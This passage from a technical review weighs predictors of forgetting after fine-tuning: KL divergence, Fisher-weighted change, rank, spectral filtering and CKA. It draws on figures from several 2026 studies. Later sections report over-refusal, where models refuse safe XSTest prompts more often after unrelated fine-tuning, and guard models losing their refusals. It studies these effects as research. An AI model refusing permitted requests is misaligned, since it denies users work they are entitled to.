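| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in hidden activations, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Change in hidden activations, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
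| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

They ran this comparison only on the small network. For language models they report a fit for forward KL but none for its rivals.

In the table, the Euclidean distance between outputs was a slightly worse predictor than the Fisher-weighted change, so output measures don't always predict better than weight-space measures. The logarithm in the KL divergence seems to matter. If longer training pushes the four unused labels in the example from 1% to 0.01% each, the Euclidean distance from the original outputs rises only from 0.85 to 0.89, while forward KL rises from 2.08 to 5.76 nats.

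An intervention by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the law better than the fits do. They worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. However, labels close to the network's existing outputs probably also require smaller weight changes, so the intervention doesn't show whether the smaller divergence or the smaller weight changes reduced forgetting.

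### Why the Fisher-weighted change did worse

For a small weight change $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$ only if both are computed on the same inputs. The gap between 0.96 and 0.58 would be odd if they were, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the new task, the digits, and computed the Fisher matrix on inputs from the previous task, presumably the clothing. The table includes neither the divergence on clothing nor the Fisher-weighted change on digits.

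The difference in data removes the contradiction, but it makes the poor Fisher result more surprising. The Fisher matrix was computed on clothing images, the same kind used to measure forgetting. A good approximation to the divergence on those images should have predicted forgetting very well, so the Fisher approximation probably failed.

The weight changes may have been too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training shifts the log-odds by 6. If the model started at 50%, the formula gives 4.5 nats, while the true divergence is 2.3. If it started at 99% and the shift goes against its preferred answer, the formula gives 0.18 nats, while the true divergence is 1.55. The fitted curve could correct for an error that was the same in every run, but not for a mix of overestimates and underestimates.

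The Fisher matrix may also have been a crude approximation. The name "Fisher-weighted L2" suggests the diagonal approximation, which ignores how weights interact. It protected the retain set poorly in McKinney and colleagues' unlearning experiments. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two weights, the Fisher matrix could have 1 for all four entries. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 then leaves the output unchanged, and $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is 0. Raising both by 1 changes the output, and $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is 4. The diagonal approximation gives 2 in both cases.

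The experiment could have settled this with little computation, because the network has only about 536,000 weights and the full expression $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ requires only inner products between the weight change and sample gradients. Comparing it with the diagonal version at several learning rates would have shown how much of the failure came from using only the matrix's diagonal and how much from the distance the weights moved.

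The design of the small task may also have made forward KL look like a better predictor than it is. Digits and clothing share the network's ten outputs, and only one extra input distinguishes the two tasks. A run that learns to answer 0 for every even digit therefore raises an output that also stands for a type of clothing. Language models also share outputs between tasks, but far less directly.

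### Replications in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy, noting that the fit's errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it isn't evidence of noise.

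There is no general reason why low divergence on one set of prompts should limit damage on another. For example, a model could keep all its answers to chemistry questions and still lose its ability to write French. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses the divergence on the old task's data. It argues that holding outputs steady on the new task's data protects old abilities only if the two kinds of data are similar enough. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the KL law as the basis for its theory of forgetting. Support for the law therefore comes from experiments, and later experiments have been less favourable to it.

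Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. They measured damage as the average drop on the other tasks, including two safety tests, so their figures combine forgetting with safety erosion. Across models, methods and datasets, the correlation between forward KL and damage was 0.52, which means a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in damage.

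Even this relationship comes mostly from the contrast between reinforcement learning, which had low divergence and little damage, and supervised fine-tuning, which had more of both. The published figures cover 18 models, and excluding the six trained by reinforcement learning lowers the correlation to about 0.37. The table shows the supervised runs, whose training answers came from either the model itself or a larger model.

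| Model and new task | Own answers: KL, damage | Larger model's answers: KL, damage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 |

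The run with the larger divergence did more damage in only two of the six rows. Divergences are also hard to compare across tasks. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic gave the Llama model a divergence of 70.6, higher than either of its supervised runs on instructions, but caused no average damage. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so sampling error could explain some of the mismatch between divergence and damage, though probably not a difference as large as the one between the Llama runs.

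Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the law on models that learned new facts from documents. They compared six models per setting and measured the correlation between forgetting and divergence on the training documents.

| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
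| Llama-3.1-8B | Invented news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Invented news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. They are too imprecise to refute the law, but they don't support it either.

The same study contains a more direct test, because one training method penalised divergence from the original model. After training on the news documents, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.2 in mathematics with the penalty and 23.9 without it, compared with 37.2 before training, but it learned fewer of the new facts with the penalty. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty raised the mathematics score only from 24.5 to 27.6, compared with 49.9 before training. Llama followed instructions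 less well with the penalty, scoring 64.9 compared with 68.1 without it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better predictor of which abilities suffer, one that requires no geometry. The abilities that had improved most between the pretrained model and its released version fell most during fine-tuning. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. The earlier gain and the later drop are both calculated from the released model's score, so measurement noise raises the correlation. But noise can't explain much of the correlation, because some of the gains were very large. Llama's instruction-following score, for example, had risen from 15.6 to 85.3. A developer who has both the pretrained and released models could make this forecast before fine-tuning.

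### The rank of the weight change

Rank, another proposed predictor, couldn't distinguish between the methods Shenfeld and colleagues tried, because every method produced a full-rank weight change. The proposal was that a change confined to a few directions should disturb the model less than a diffuse one. The updates looked sparse because the weights were stored in a low-precision format that rounded small changes away.

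Full rank is a strict standard, and researchers usually prefer softer measures, which can give very different values for the same matrix. For example, if a weight change has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, counting the values above 1% of the largest gives 100. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, is 1.99.

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared rank measures of weight changes with their values for random matrices of the same shape. After instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the change looked random by the count, which was 97.3% of full rank, compared with 99.6% for noise. It looked highly concentrated by stable rank, which was 9.7% of full rank, compared with 43.6% for noise.

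Even with a noise baseline, stable rank indicated little about what the model had learned. It was 0.093 after training on Wikipedia and 0.094 after training on code. Preference training gave 0.053 with real preferences and 0.055 when Altaf swapped half of the preference labels at random. The model trained on real preferences chose the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the one trained on swapped labels performed at chance. Stable rank was nearly the same for these two changes despite their different effects on the intended behaviour, so it is unlikely to separate them by side effects.

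The effective rank of the full weight matrix is even less informative. Post-training changed it by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B. A random weight change as large as the one from post-training changed the effective rank by 0.5% and cut accuracy on school mathematics from 59.5% to about 4%. This drop in accuracy also qualifies the finding by Peng and colleagues that random changes caused almost no forgetting in image classifiers. They studied the first 80 steps of training, whereas Altaf's random change was as large as an entire post-training stage.

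### Filtering the weight change

If off-target damage comes from an identifiable part of the weight change, removing that part should repair the model. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) treats each matrix of the weight change as a few strong directions that carry the new task, plus random noise from training. Its method, DG-Hard, sets the small singular values of each matrix to zero and needs no data or further training. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.86 times the median singular value, which is the best cutoff, according to random-matrix theory, for recovering a low-rank signal from uniform noise.

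Two models were fine-tuned separately on seven tasks, and the 14 resulting models were tested on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least three percentage points in 30 of the 126 comparisons and raised it by at least that much in 55. The table compares DG-Hard with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| | DG-Hard | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|
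| Damage repaired | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Incidental improvements kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy kept on the new task | 97.3% | 97.5% |

Plain averaging repaired nearly as much of the damage, and the difference is within the reported uncertainty. Much of the repair may therefore come from shrinking the weight change rather than from finding the harmful part. The singular values were more useful for deciding which incidental improvements to keep.

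Altaf's experiments support the same conclusion, although they used different cutoffs. On school mathematics, shrinking the weaker directions of Qwen3-0.6B's post-training change left accuracy at 62.9%, compared with 62.3% without any edit. Shrinking every direction equally, to reach the same overall size of change, raised accuracy to 65.8%. On a set of hard science questions, both edits that substantially shrank the change seemed to reduce average accuracy.

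Abro and Tahir also measured over-refusal. After they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset with no safety purpose, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. The DG-Hard filter reduced them to 4.0%. But in four of the six models they tested, fine-tuning had reduced over-refusal, and the filter increased it again in all four. The filter mostly moves behaviour back towards the original model, whether or not the change from fine-tuning was harmful. Abro and Tahir give no safety results for WiSE-FT, so we can't tell whether plain averaging does the same.

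The repair scores also don't show whether the part that the filter removes can predict damage. To do so, it would have to be larger in runs that did more damage.

### Similarity of internal representations

Change can also be measured in a model's hidden states, as Hossain, Puppala and colleagues did in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They compared two measures on three guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. Displacement is the distance hidden states move along directions chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities between prompts before and after training, so it stays at 1 if all the hidden states rotate together.

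Each model was fine-tuned on 2,000 Alpaca examples, with and without a penalty on displacement. Because the training data were ordinary instructions, the study concerns safety erosion.

| Model and training | Refusals before and after | CKA | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, no penalty | 85%, 0% | 0.00 | 48.6 |
| Granite Guardian, penalty | 85%, 75% | 0.98 | 30.4 |
| LlamaGuard, no penalty | 5%, 15% | 0.83 | 46.0 |
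| LlamaGuard, penalty | 5%, 25% | 0.83 | 38.0 |
| WildGuard, no penalty | 35%, 5% | 0.83 | 17.2 |
| WildGuard, penalty | 35%, 20% | 0.86 | 17.2 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the structure of the representations predicts safety more reliably than displacement does. Granite Guardian fits this conclusion well, because with the penalty its hidden states still moved far while CKA and refusals stayed high. The other two models don't fit it, since CKA was 0.83 both in a run where refusals rose from 5% to 15% and in one where they fell from 35% to 5%.

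The behavioural measure is weak too. Each refusal rate comes from a keyword search of the answers to 20 prompts. Before training, the search classified 90% of LlamaGuard's answers as neither refusal nor compliance. A guard model normally labels a request instead of declining it, so the search may have missed correct answers. After training without the penalty, none of Granite Guardian's answers counted as refusal or compliance, which suggests general breakdown more than a specific loss of safety.

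The paper weights its penalty by average squared activations rather than Fisher information, although it calls the penalty Fisher-weighted. These weights measure how large the hidden states are in each direction, not how sensitive the outputs are to a change in that direction, so the results don't test curvature.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a clearer contrast when they compared models' representations of Wikipedia paragraphs using a measure related to CKA. At similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which also caused more forgetting. This shows that lower similarity can accompany more forgetting, but not that similarity would rank runs of the same method by how much they forget.

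### The missing test on over-refusal

No published study appears to have tested whether a curvature measure predicts over-refusal across several refusal-training runs. Abro and Tahir report XSTest scores and the spectra of weight changes, but they didn't train for refusal. The experiments behind GOAL used refusal training, but they tested gradient couplings over a single step rather than curvature across whole runs.

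*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured refusal and over-refusal together, but changed the model's hidden states directly instead of training it. Both rates rose as any of several refusal directions was added with increasing strength. The gap between them was widest at intermediate strengths and closed at higher ones. If refusal training behaves similarly, this is another reason to compare runs only at equal success on harmful prompts.

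The KL law has not been tested on over-refusal either, though it may work well there. Harmful prompts resemble their harmless look-alikes much more than chemistry questions resemble French, so divergence on the harmful prompts might carry over to the look-alikes. But much of this divergence is intended. If a model answers a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time, cutting that to 1% in favour of "Sorry" produces a divergence of 3.8 nats. Cutting it to 0.1% produces 5.9 nats, although the two resulting models would be hard to tell apart on a safety benchmark.

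Low divergence in the wording of refusals isn't enough to prevent the damage either. Gupta and colleagues used safe replies generated by the model itself, which should have kept its outputs relatively close to its original style, yet refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts still rose sharply.

A direct test would need a few dozen refusal-training runs from one starting model, varying the refusal wording, harmless data and optimizer. Researchers would stop each run at the same rate of compliance with difficult harmful prompts, then compare how well several measures rank the runs by XSTest refusals. The measures should include forward KL on the harmful prompts, Fisher overlap on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the signed change in refusal margin and the length of the weight change. Fisher overlap, which uses curvature, would have to predict the ranking better than the length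 of the weight change to justify the extra computation.
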